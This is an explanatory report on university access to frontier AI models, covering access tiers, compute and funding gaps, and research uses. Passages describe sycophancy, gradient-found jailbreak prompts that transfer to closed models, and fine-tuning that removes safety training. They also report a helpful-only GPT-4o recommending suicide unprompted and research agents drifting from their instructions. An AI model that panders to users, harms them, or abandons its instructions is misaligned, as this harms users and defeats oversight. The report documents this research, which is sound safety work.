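# University access to frontier AI models: the proposals, their costs and their risks

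## What would unrestricted access to a frontier model mean?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At present these are large language models, programs that take in and produce text, write software, and work through long tasks on a computer. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were both frontier models when they came out in 2026, but newer models overtake each frontier model within months.

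A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well and answers usefully. Anyone with the weights and enough compute (the computing power used to train or run models) can run, copy and alter the model. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these are called open-weight models. CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) lists the Chinese models Kimi and DeepSeek and the American models Llama and Gemma among those that colleges can build on. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and charge for the models' answers.

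### Why the weights stay with the company

Money explains much of why companies don't publish their best models' weights. According to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted in June, companies earn back a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up and margins shrink. A company that published the weights on release day would lose that advantage, because any firm with servers could then sell the same model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes this happening with Chinese open-weight models, where competition between hosts drives the price towards the cost of computing. The leading American companies withhold the weights of even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, the training of a smaller model to imitate a better one.

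OpenAI and Anthropic publicly say that closed weights help prevent misuse, according to IBTimes UK's *Experts Warn OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists Is a Quiet Land*, and researchers answer that limited access weakens reproducibility and independent testing. A company can switch off an account, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) treats this as grounds for special caution. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (2026), by the academic researchers Asawa and Gonzalez, argues for more openness but concedes that nobody has found a way to enforce safeguards on weights after release. Closed weights also serve the companies' commercial interests, which makes it hard for an outsider to judge how much safety influences the policy.

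Researchers therefore use a closed model remotely, usually through a seat or an API. A seat is one person's subscription account, with usage limits. CalMatters reports that the University of California's earlier contract with OpenAI set a minimum of $10 per user per month for a seat, while individual plans cost up to $200. An API lets a program send requests to a model on the company's computers. The company usually charges by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and some researchers pay with prepaid or donated credits.

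### The levels of access

Kembery and Reed lay out access as a grid, with groups of users (governments, trusted auditors, the research community, the public) down one side and four styles of access across the top: chat, an API that returns text, an API for fine-tuning, and downloadable weights. University research needs two more levels, verified access and access to internal states, making six in total.

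| Level | What the researcher can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chat seat | Put questions and files to the model by hand, or set it a task | A mathematician asks for a proof and checks it line by line |
| API | Send requests from a program, thousands at a time, and log every answer | A political scientist has the model classify 200,000 parliamentary speeches under one fixed instruction |
| Verified access | Make some requests that the model would otherwise refuse | A security researcher has the model take apart a piece of malware |
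| Fine-tuning | Train the existing model further on chosen data | A safety researcher trains a model on insecure code and checks whether its answers to unrelated questions change |
| Internal states | Read, and sometimes change, the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer | A researcher looks for an internal pattern that separates true statements from false ones |
| Full weights | Run, copy, alter and keep the model without asking anyone | A laboratory repeats an experiment on exactly the same model five years later |

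A researcher with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its weights or internal states. Everything on this list down to verified access is black-box. Fine-tuning through an API is in between, since the researcher changes the weights without seeing them.

Verified access reduces a model's safeguards, the measures that make it refuse or limit certain requests, but does not remove them. It fits awkwardly into a single ladder of access levels because it changes what the model will answer without showing users any more of its internal workings. Safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the text. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, OpenAI checks the identity of people who defend computer systems, and its classifiers then refuse fewer of their requests for work such as finding vulnerabilities or analysing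 malware. OpenAI still blocks credential theft, the deployment of malware and attacks on other people's systems. Approved users must also follow the ordinary usage policies, and OpenAI keeps its more permissive models for an invitation-only programme.

Researchers can study a model's internal states without having its weights if a host runs the model and sends back only the intermediate numbers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes the National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American service that does this free for widely used open-weight models. This is a form of structured access, which means controlled access to a model through an interface, without handing over the weights. Whether a company would offer it for a frontier model depends more on security and commercial secrecy than on feasibility.

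A researcher with a model's full weights no longer depends on the company, but must find and pay for the machines to run it. For the largest models, this is beyond an ordinary laboratory.

### Five limits that people mean by "restricted"

People who call for unrestricted access may want to remove any of five limits: price, usage caps, safeguards, depth of access, and the provider's right to refuse or revoke access. In practice, a programme can easily remove one limit without changing the others.

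A lower subscription price does not remove the cap on usage. The regular Claude Team plan costs $20 a month for a standard seat and $100 for a premium one, according to the University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists*, and Anthropic's offer to scientists cuts those monthly prices to zero and $15 for a year. Under the terms of Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), use beyond the seat's allocation is charged at the standard rate, and the discount does not apply to the API. An astronomer with a free standard seat who sent 200,000 abstracts through the API for sorting would still pay the full API price.

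Paying for access does not change a model's safeguards. Classifiers sometimes block harmless work by mistake, and a company can reduce those errors without allowing anything new. A researcher who wants fewer errors is asking for much less than one who wants help developing attacks. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic claims that its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before. It attributes part of the improvement to a rule change: Fable 5.1 may now help find software vulnerabilities, but it may not help develop attacks that exploit them.

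The lower half of the table describes limits on depth of access. A person could have a free account with no usage cap and no classifiers and still see only the model's text.

The provider's right to refuse or revoke access underlies the other four, because a company can usually take back whatever it grants. Anthropic decides who is eligible for the scientists' plan "in its sole discretion" and may modify, suspend or end the offer at any time, although laboratories already on the promotional price would normally keep it until their year is up. A government can also override the provider. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that the US government issued a directive against Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after the model's launch. The technology news site DIGIT reported that the model returned after the government reversed its export controls.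 A university's contract with the company would not have prevented the interruption.

### Using a model and studying one

A chemist who wants help planning the synthesis of a possible drug needs use access, which is access to a model as a tool for research on something else. Price and caps matter to her, and safeguards may matter more. When Anthropic announced the free seats, it said that researchers in biology and chemistry would for now have only its Opus-class models, because its Fable models block professional biology and drug development queries. Anthropic is worried about dual use, since the same knowledge can serve medicine and weapons. An exemption would help the chemist, and there are a few routes to one. Anthropic has told applicants for its rare-disease grants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers may be eligible, and it has set up an access programme with the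 US government for the advanced biology capabilities of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The model's weights would be of little use to her, because she is studying a molecule rather than the model, and she would have to run the model herself.

An interpretability researcher tries to work out, from the numbers inside a model, how it arrives at its answers. He needs study access, meaning access for examining the model itself, which may require fine-tuning, internal states or versions with fewer safeguards. Neither the chemist's exemption nor an unlimited free seat would help him much. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* concludes that closed models are currently generally unsuitable for interpretability research and for evaluating and comparing models. He can study open-weight models instead, as many researchers do, but he then can't check whether his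 findings hold for the frontier model that prompted the question.

Some research on models requires only API access. For example, a researcher can use the API to measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice. But a systematic attempt to provoke bad answers looks much like an attack to the company, which may close her account. The remedy is a safe harbour, a promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test a model in good faith under stated rules. It would narrow the provider's right to revoke access and require almost no compute.

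The two kinds of access also carry different dangers. The main danger of use access is that the model's answers could help someone who wants a weapon. For study access, Kembery and Reed mention that models could be stolen and that deeper access might let someone train the safeguards away. Checking the chemist's purpose addresses the danger of use access but does little about a laboratory with poor computer security.

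### Which limits the proposals would lift

Most of the attention goes to the depth of access and the provider's discretion. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) suggests giving outside researchers only the depth of access that each study requires. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) also favours structured access, along with outside auditing and publicly funded computers, the last of which concerns price. Kembery and Reed would let companies revoke access, but only under conditions they had committed to in advance.

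Asawa and Gonzalez come closest to a general demand. They want secure white-box access for trusted researchers, and they object to companies deciding who gets access, what those people may study and when it ends. They also want governments, industry and philanthropists to pay for new public-interest institutions. Their proposals therefore address price, depth and revocation, but they say that releasing every model without restriction would not always be best for society.

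Other proposals aim to give universities access that a company could not revoke. The entrepreneur Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, proposes an open research commons with the resources to work at the frontier. The media scholar Schneider, in *An inference cooperative for academic AI*, proposes a shared academic service running open-weight models, which he says are often only months behind the best. The Manhattan Institute would give companies antitrust protection in return for regularly releasing capable open-weight versions of their models, once these pass independent risk evaluations. Schneider's plan, and probably the Manhattan Institute's, would give universities something less than a frontier model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would instead make access conditional, with three tiers based on a system's capability,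 autonomy, safety and field of use.

None of these proposals would remove all five limits, which is understandable. A researcher free of all five would hold the weights of a frontier model without safeguards and could run it indefinitely on someone else's computers. The companies' own programmes for academics mostly lower the price and raise the caps for about a year.

### Who would have the access

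OpenAI and Anthropic open their academic programs to only some university researchers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* is open to research faculty and postdoctoral researchers in supported countries who have published within the past three years in a listed field of science, mathematics or engineering. The list omits history and economics. Students cannot apply on their own but can join if an approved researcher invites them, according to the University of Oklahoma's staff guidance, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Anthropic verifies the head of a laboratory, who may then add postdocs, graduate students and other researchers, up to 25 seats in all.

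A researcher who is awarded AI access may still lack the university's permission to use it as intended, because the university has its own rules. The chemist Lavinda (2026) calls this the authorisation gap in *After the Award*. Of the ten programmes she examined, all open or due to reopen in September 2026, five restricted applications to certain types of institution.

Researchers outside the United States and the other supported countries start with less access. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes researchers in the Global South, and at poorer universities generally, who often rely on restricted free tiers or older models. Nationality can also affect access within the United States, because US export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even on American soil. Depending on its wording,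 a new control on a model could bar a foreign postdoc in Boston from using the model while colleagues in the same laboratory kept their access.

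## How far behind the companies are universities in money and computing power?

In the early 2010s, university laboratories built most of the machine-learning models that used the most computing power for their time. Ten years later, they built about a tenth of them. Besiroglu and colleagues documented this decline in January 2024, but their data end around 2022, so the study shows how the gap opened rather than how wide it is now.

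### How the gap opened

The researchers began with a dataset of about 650 notable models. A model qualified if it improved on the best existing results, had historical importance or was among the most cited of its period. They dropped models that qualified only because many people used them, since companies have customers and including those models would have tilted the result towards industry. From the rest they took the quarter that used the most compute relative to other models of the same period, and sorted them by where their authors worked. Academic laboratories produced around 65% of this group in the early 2010s and around 10% in the early 2020s. The share produced by teams working only in industry reached about 81% in 2022.

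Training compute was doubling about every six months, so a laboratory had to spend far more each year just to stay in the top quarter. The gap was widest for large language models and image generators. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, industry alone produced 16 and academia alone produced one. The largest model of this kind from an academic-led team, ProtT5-XXL, used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest, even though the team had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory.

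The gap was smaller in everyday research. In papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. Only around 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics.

None of this proves that a shortage of compute pushed academics out. Besiroglu and colleagues also counted words connected with heavy computing in abstracts from the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. A 10% rise in such words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams. The measure is crude, because the list includes words like "size", "memory" and "days". A commercially promising topic could also attract both companies and large computers. The team names causes other than money as well. Few academic groups employ engineers who can run a large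 cluster, and many academics prefer questions that need less computing.

### Where the thousandfold figure comes from

*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives a much larger estimate. It says companies have over 1,000 times more compute than universities and produce models 50 times larger. The published summary of the brief gives no calculation for either number. The closest it comes to a basis is a list of purchases of the H100, then Nvidia's best GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that does most AI computing). In the same week, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 and Meta that it would buy 350,000, a ratio of nearly 1,200. The summary's other figures for companies and universities give quite different ratios.

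| University's H100 purchase | xAI's training cluster (100,000) | Meta's purchase (350,000) | Microsoft's planned stock (1.8 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton (300) | 333 times | 1,167 times | 6,000 times |
| Harvard (384) | 260 times | 911 times | 4,688 times |
| University of Texas at Austin (600) | 167 times | 583 times | 3,000 times |

A reasonable estimate of the ratio between a very large buyer and a rich university is therefore about a thousand, but only as an order of magnitude. The company figures measure different things, since one covers a single cluster, one a purchase and one a company's whole stock, much of which serves paying customers. Klyman and colleagues describe these three universities as among the best equipped in the world, so the ratio for an ordinary university would be higher.

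The claim about model size is harder to update because, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their most compute-intensive models. Size is also a weaker guide to quality than it was. Olmo 3.1 Think, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has about 32 billion parameters and xAI's Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many, yet the index describes their results on several tests as comparable. That description is a little generous, since on the one mathematics exam that the index charts, an Olmo 3 model scored 78% and four company models all scored above 91%.

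Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. The estimate draws on chip companies' revenues, financial disclosures and analysts' reports, so the trend is more reliable than the exact count. If that growth continues, a university that buys a cluster and adds nothing will have less than a third of its original share of the world's AI computing a year later.

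Even together, universities can't easily buy computing power as fast as the companies do. *Universities would prefer not to*, an opinion piece by Robbins, a literary scholar and former university administrator, gives the example of Empire AI, a consortium in New York. By her account, ten universities took two years and spent $340 million to reach about 400 GPUs, while xAI set up 100,000 in Memphis in 122 days.

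### Who builds the leading models now

The AI Index counts 95 notable models for 2025. Industry produced 87, industry and academia together produced five, academia alone produced one, and other kinds of organisation produced the remaining two. For 2023, Klyman and colleagues attributed 15 models to academia and 51 to industry.

Both counts have limitations. The 2025 figures use a list that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing models for technical advances, historical significance or high citation rates. Stanford HAI says the list is not a census, and the totals for past years change because Epoch AI keeps adding older models. A university model for a little-studied language might be very useful and never appear. The figure of "one" is best read as "almost none" among models that attract the field's attention.

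Universities had nearly stopped producing the leading models, but they still wrote most of the research papers on foundation models, the large general models that other people adapt to their own purposes. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers about 6,500 conference papers on these models from 2022 to 2024. The senior author worked in academia on 4,851 of them and in industry on 1,425.

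### What an academic can actually use

A doctoral student can use only part of the computing power a university owns. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked academics what hardware they could use for a single project. The typical answer was four GPUs for a few days at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and only 10% had access to H100s. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. One respondent described waiting two or three days for a turn.

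Only 50 people from 35 institutions answered, and the team recruited them in April 2024 through word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat groups. People with a grievance about computing may have been more likely to reply. Computing resources varied widely between institutions. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs and no cluster, while a Swiss respondent expected 10,000 H100s to serve all Swiss universities.

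Hao and colleagues later surveyed 229 first authors, most of them academics, and found a similar pattern. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs, and the most common range was one to four. The survey covered only projects that were carried out, so it missed any that researchers did not attempt for lack of computing power. Published papers would have been a poor source for these figures, because only about one in six stated how many GPUs the work had used. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's answer, 46% of authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated, partly because they had left some experiments out of the paper.

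The most recent evidence comes from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, in which Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected the GPUs reported in 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. Among the 2025 papers that gave a count, fewer than 12% used nine or more GPUs. The chips had improved a great deal, and the combined peak speed of the median paper's hardware rose about fourteenfold in five years. Over the same period, the compute used to train notable models would have grown a thousandfold or more if it doubled every five or six months. The comparison is rough, because peak speed and total training compute are different quantities and some of the papers are by companies, but academics fell further behind even though their equipment got much better.

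### The money

After first-quarter results, the technology news site Tom's Hardware put the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at about $725 billion. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university computing research, has a budget of roughly $9 billion for all fields of science, including AI. The four companies plan to spend about eighty times that amount.

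This comparison is a weak measure of the gap in research resources. Capital spending pays for land, buildings, power equipment and chips that last for years and mostly serve customers, while a science grant pays largely for people's time. Public money also comes from agencies other than NSF. The US Department of Energy, for example, opened a $293 million competition for AI in science in March 2026. The four companies also don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, although both rent computing from large cloud companies. Still, no plausible increase in a science agency's budget would let universities match the companies' construction.

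Research money is becoming more concentrated among universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that median research spending at American computing departments with doctoral programmes rose about 50% between 2020 and 2025, without adjusting for inflation. In the last year of that period, spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles stayed nearly flat. The figures cover 57 departments and exclude colleges that teach mainly undergraduates.

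NSF's own awards followed the same pattern in fiscal 2025. Its total funding held steady, but it made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of applications that succeeded fell from 26% to 19%. This is effectively a cut for researchers with modest ideas and no track record. Applying also takes time, which poorer universities have less of. The Department of Energy's competition had a first deadline about six weeks after it opened, which was much easier to meet for a university with grant-writing staff and existing partners than for one where the professor does the paperwork between classes.

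Spending on computing research also varies by state. Allen and Taufer compared 146 American universities with the highest level of research activity. In states that qualify for a federal programme for places with less research funding, the median university spent $6.1 million on computing research, against $14.9 million elsewhere. Some universities are therefore further behind the companies than others, and the same free subscription or grant of credits would affect a rich department and a poor one very differently.

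### Staff and students

Companies also have more people who know how to build large models. Klyman and colleagues compare an average salary of $113,000 for an American computer science professor with $335,000 for an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta. The second figure is total compensation, so the gap in basic salary is probably smaller. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) cites reports that Meta offered some researchers signing packages of $100 million or more.

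A smaller share of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2024 than in 2022, according to the latest figures in Stanford HAI's 2026 index, which come from an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. In 2022, 280 went into industry and 79 into academia. In 2024, 288 went into industry and 145 into academia. Industry's share of those with a recorded job in industry, academia or government fell from 77% to 65%. (Robbins gives the fall as 77% to 62.75%, but only the lower figure also counts graduates in other situations, including the unemployed.) The index's summary says that all of the growth went to academia, but by the index's own counts academia took 66 of the 80 extra graduates.

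Nearly two thirds of new AI PhDs go to companies, whereas in 2011 they were equally likely to go to companies or academia, according to Klyman and colleagues. The survey covers only people who have just finished a doctorate, so it leaves out professors who resign and students who leave before finishing. The evidence for those departures is mostly testimony. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026) report that friends and colleagues of theirs have left academic posts, including at Stanford and the University of Texas. This is good evidence that such departures happen at prestigious universities, but it doesn't show how often.

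Pay is only part of what draws people to the AI companies. Frazier points out that staff there work with models months ahead of anything the public can use. Klyman and colleagues make a similar point about computing power, which determines how large an experiment a researcher can run. Better access might therefore help universities keep some people, but it wouldn't raise their salaries. It also wouldn't give students practice in building large models. Stanford HAI's directors argue that students learn this best inside large teams of researchers and software engineers, and universities have few such teams.

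### Which part of the gap could access close?

Access to a company's model is little help to someone who needs to train one. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text. Researchers at first credited much of its success to the mathematical objective used to train it. A team later trained models under controlled conditions and found that the objective had received too much credit. Such an experiment requires training a model several times and changing one ingredient each time. Nobody can do that through a chat window or an API, and even the full weights of the finished model would not be enough.

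A university doesn't need its own GPUs to use a frontier model through an API. When a historian sends documents to the model, the company's computers process them. Her use is limited by the price, the usage cap and the company's permission. This part of the gap could close almost entirely for models on public sale, but the companies' unreleased models would still be out of reach.

Examining a model falls in between. To read the internal states of a large open-weight model, a researcher has to run it on enough connected machines to hold it. In Khandelwal and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents said that their institution's cluster could not spread one job across several machines, and one complained that this made it hard to fit models above about seven billion parameters. The National Deep Inference Fabric removes that obstacle for the open-weight models it hosts, but researchers would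 need a similar service from the companies to examine closed frontier models.

### Do universities need to train frontier models?

Plenty of evidence counts against Klyman and colleagues' view that academia must play a leading role in developing frontier AI. Only 13.3% of the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues classified were about pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Nearly half were about how finished models behave and perform in use, and over a third were about adapting them. Researchers used open-weight Llama models most. Some of the most useful academic contributions have been methods that were then widely adopted. Robbins mentions FlashAttention, a technique from Stanford for running language models more efficiently, and Chatbot Arena, a system for comparing models that began at Berkeley.

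Chen and colleagues tested whether papers that use more powerful hardware are more influential. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of reported computing capability but only 27% to 32% of citations. After the team adjusted for factors such as topic and year, a tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale of citation rank. So hardware helps a little, but a paper's influence depends mostly on other things.

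This evidence is limited as a case for leaving things as they are, because it covers only papers whose researchers had enough computing to finish them. Someone who gave up on a question because it needed 200 GPUs does not appear in the data. The companies' most advanced work is often missing too, because company laboratories increasingly prefer blog posts and product launches to peer-reviewed papers, according to Stanford HAI's directors. Fewer than four in ten of the papers gave enough detail for Chen and colleagues to measure their hardware fully.

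The argument against universities training their own models seems right for the very largest models, but it is much less convincing for the scale just below. A university that spent its whole research budget on training one of the largest would probably produce something worse than what it could rent, and would have no money left to study questions that companies have little reason to ask. Khandelwal and colleagues showed that, with careful engineering, an academic group can train Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, in 18 days on four good GPUs. The original developers used 64 GPUs for three days. The version with 6.9 billion parameters would take the same group 170 days, which is too long for most doctoral students to wait for one result. Most of the academics in their survey wanted to run more expensive experiments than they could. Empire AI saw the same demand for its first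 machine, which had 104 GPUs. According to Robbins, researchers submitted more than 300 proposals, and the machine could support 90.

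## What could researchers do with fuller access that they cannot do now?

Outsiders who test a frontier model mostly have black-box access, meaning they send it prompts and read the replies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors, who check a model independently for risks, need more than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still described black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations. A university researcher who wants to know why a model behaves as it does faces the same limits.

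### What outputs alone cannot show

One of Casper and colleagues' examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to its users' politics. She can write thousands of pairs of questions that differ only in whether the user claims to be conservative or liberal, and compare the answers. This can show that the chatbot panders, but it can't rule pandering out, because she can't test every possible conversation.

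She also can't tell what produced the answers. A commercial chatbot may be a model with filters around it, and black-box access doesn't let her study the two separately. She could ask the model to explain an answer, but such explanations tend not to match how it reached the answer. A company that knew her questions could train the model to pass them without removing the bias.

With access to internal states, she could train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from the numbers inside the model. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't tailor its answers to them. Casper and colleagues regard this as stronger evidence than a set of answers that show no tailoring, but the classifier might be too crude to find information that is there. If the classifier succeeds, she still has to test whether the model uses the information by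 altering those numbers and seeing whether the answers change. That requires permission to modify internal states as well as read them.

White-box access also makes it easier to search for failures. Researchers can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output, and a program can use them to find a prompt that makes the model misbehave. These prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be unlikely to think of them. Outsiders have partly worked around the lack of gradients for closed models by building such prompts on open models and then using them successfully against GPT-4 and Claude 2.

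Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model has but doesn't normally display. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a little further training on harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safety training. A model that refuses every question about poisons may therefore still be able to answer them, but its refusals look the same as those of a model that can't. Companies make "helpful-only" versions with fewer safeguards, which follow requests without the usual refusals. Access to one would help researchers tell the two cases apart without any new training. They could also compare it with the public product to see how much of the product's good behaviour depends on the safeguards.

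Researchers cannot answer some questions without knowing how the company trained the model. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human ratings. After publication, several credible sources told the author that the model had received no such training, so the explanation no longer held.

There is also a reasonable case for black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any audit, because it examines the system as it would behave in practice and works whatever the model's internal design. It also carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues argue. Black-box tests are good at showing that a model behaves in a certain way, but poor at showing why or at ruling a behaviour out.

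### The projects that researchers gave up

Bucknall and Trager tried to find out how much these limits affect research. They collected 66 papers on AI safety in April 2023, recorded how the authors had accessed the models they studied, and interviewed 12 researchers.

Forty-four of the papers were about alignment (making models behave as their users intend) or interpretability, and none of these relied on an API alone. Twenty-five used models built by the researchers or their employer, 17 used open-source models, and two combined several kinds of access. An API was more often enough for evaluating models' abilities and safety, and a third of the 15 papers on that subject used only an API.

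Authors at private firms studied their own organisation's models in 26 of 37 papers, while academics did so in one of 18. The sample exaggerates the importance of company research because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI laboratories, then added papers that cited those. The sample is better evidence of what access each method needs than of who does most safety research.

Seven of the 12 interviewees, all academics, said that access often determined which projects they pursued. One could not study how fine-tuning changes models without a practical way to fine-tune one. Seven also raised the problem of abilities that appear only in larger models. For example, a researcher wanted to know how models track a variable, such as an "x" that stands for a particular word. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models of the time struggled, and there is little point in looking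 for a mechanism in a model that can't do the task.

Open models have improved since 2023, so that project might be possible today, but researchers face the same difficulty whenever an ability first appears in a closed model. Interviews can reveal abandoned projects that published papers leave out, though twelve interviews are too few to show how many there have been.

### A recent case: models that go wrong after fine-tuning

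Deeper access can let researchers study effects that fine-tuning creates, which they couldn't find by prompting the original model. One surprising example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write bad code or give bad advice on one subject may start giving harmful answers on many others.

OpenAI's own researchers had the most access. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they studied features inside GPT-4o that influence emergent misalignment, and found that a small amount of training on correct answers could suppress it. They also noticed that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, used for internal tests, recommended suicide to users unprompted, and that further training on harmless human data made this worse. Outside researchers couldn't have discovered this because they didn't have the model.

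Outside researchers have had to work with older or smaller models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, because it was the largest frontier model the public could fine-tune through OpenAI's API. The other two models in the study were open-weight, with 32 and 36 billion parameters.

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. In May 2026 it barred organisations that had never used the service from starting, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop its remaining customers from creating new fine-tuning jobs. A doctoral student whose university has never used the service can no longer begin a project that depends on it.

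Open-weight models can replace much of this access, but perhaps not all of it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only two of the 12 open models tested, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation between model size and severity was 0.67. If that pattern holds, the effect is hardest to study on the models that a typical laboratory can afford to train. The pattern is not settled, because other researchers have used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as a standard subject for this work.

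The same study shows the value of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. In most cases the models learned their task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the task performance. Customers of a closed API couldn't inspect checkpoints, but the team found that they could make the training steps smaller instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment with little loss of performance, so deeper access would have helped here but wasn't essential.

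### What scientists have achieved by using models

OpenAI's first evidence for the benefits of use access is the number of people using ChatGPT for science. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, reports that roughly 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics and send about 8.4 million messages.

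These are the company's own figures, and OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) had already given nearly the same numbers in January. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) reported them that month. OpenAI had classified a random sample of anonymised conversations from 2025, counting a message as advanced if it was research-oriented and needed at least graduate-level expertise to answer. The number of advanced messages per week had grown by 47% over the year. Either growth then stopped or, as seems more likely, the company reused its January figures in July.

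The figures show wide interest and work out at six or seven messages per person per week. OpenAI also reports that the heaviest users in each field give the model longer tasks. Nearly 7% of their requests were for work that would take a person at least four hours, compared with 3.5% for other researchers. None of these figures measure whether the answers were correct or the research improved.

Individual results are more persuasive when someone other than the company has checked them, and the clearest cases are in mathematics. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 contributed to solving several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Another AI system, Aristotle, translated GPT-5.2's arguments into Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof step by step, and the mathematician Terence Tao validated the solutions. The list of Erdős problems now records three of them as proved and one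 as disproved. OpenAI's report acknowledges that Erdős problems vary enormously in difficulty.

In biology, researchers have to check an AI system's hypotheses in a laboratory. Robin, a system of AI agents from the nonprofit FutureHouse, proposed the glaucoma drug ripasudil as a possible treatment for a common form of age-related blindness, according to R&D World's description of a paper in *Nature*. Human researchers ran the experiments. Ripasudil is now a candidate worth investigating, but it is far from a proven treatment. Google's Co-Scientist took two days to produce a hypothesis that matched a mechanism a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing. That is impressive if Google's account is right, but the evidence that the hypothesis was true came from the Imperial team's earlier work.

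All of these researchers already had access to a model. Their results show that models can help with research, but not how much more science would follow from giving access to another 100,000 people. Researchers and companies also publicize successes, but usually don't report a week wasted on a plausible but false proof. A better test would compare similar researchers with and without access.

### Can the models do research by themselves?

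Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the more ambitious claim that researchers could hand a whole project to a model. They gave AI agents the central questions from two good NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables of figures no longer resemble the data it was built to handle. The answers were not online, so the agents could not have looked them up or memorised them.

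An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools. The agents here ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in API credits, money for GPUs and full access to the web. They could get comments on their drafts from AI reviewers. The original authors set the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the results as they would conference submissions.

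The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues traced the failure to five recurring problems:

- The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable. They rejected reasonable hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets.
- They responded unimaginatively to criticism. When AI reviewers found basic flaws, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats.
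- They did not backtrack effectively. One agent abandoned six approaches in its first 14 hours and then never changed direction, although it had more than 100 hours left.
- They managed their resources badly. Both finished with more than half of their API credits unspent.
- They drifted from their instructions. One planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five, and both exceeded the conference's page limit.

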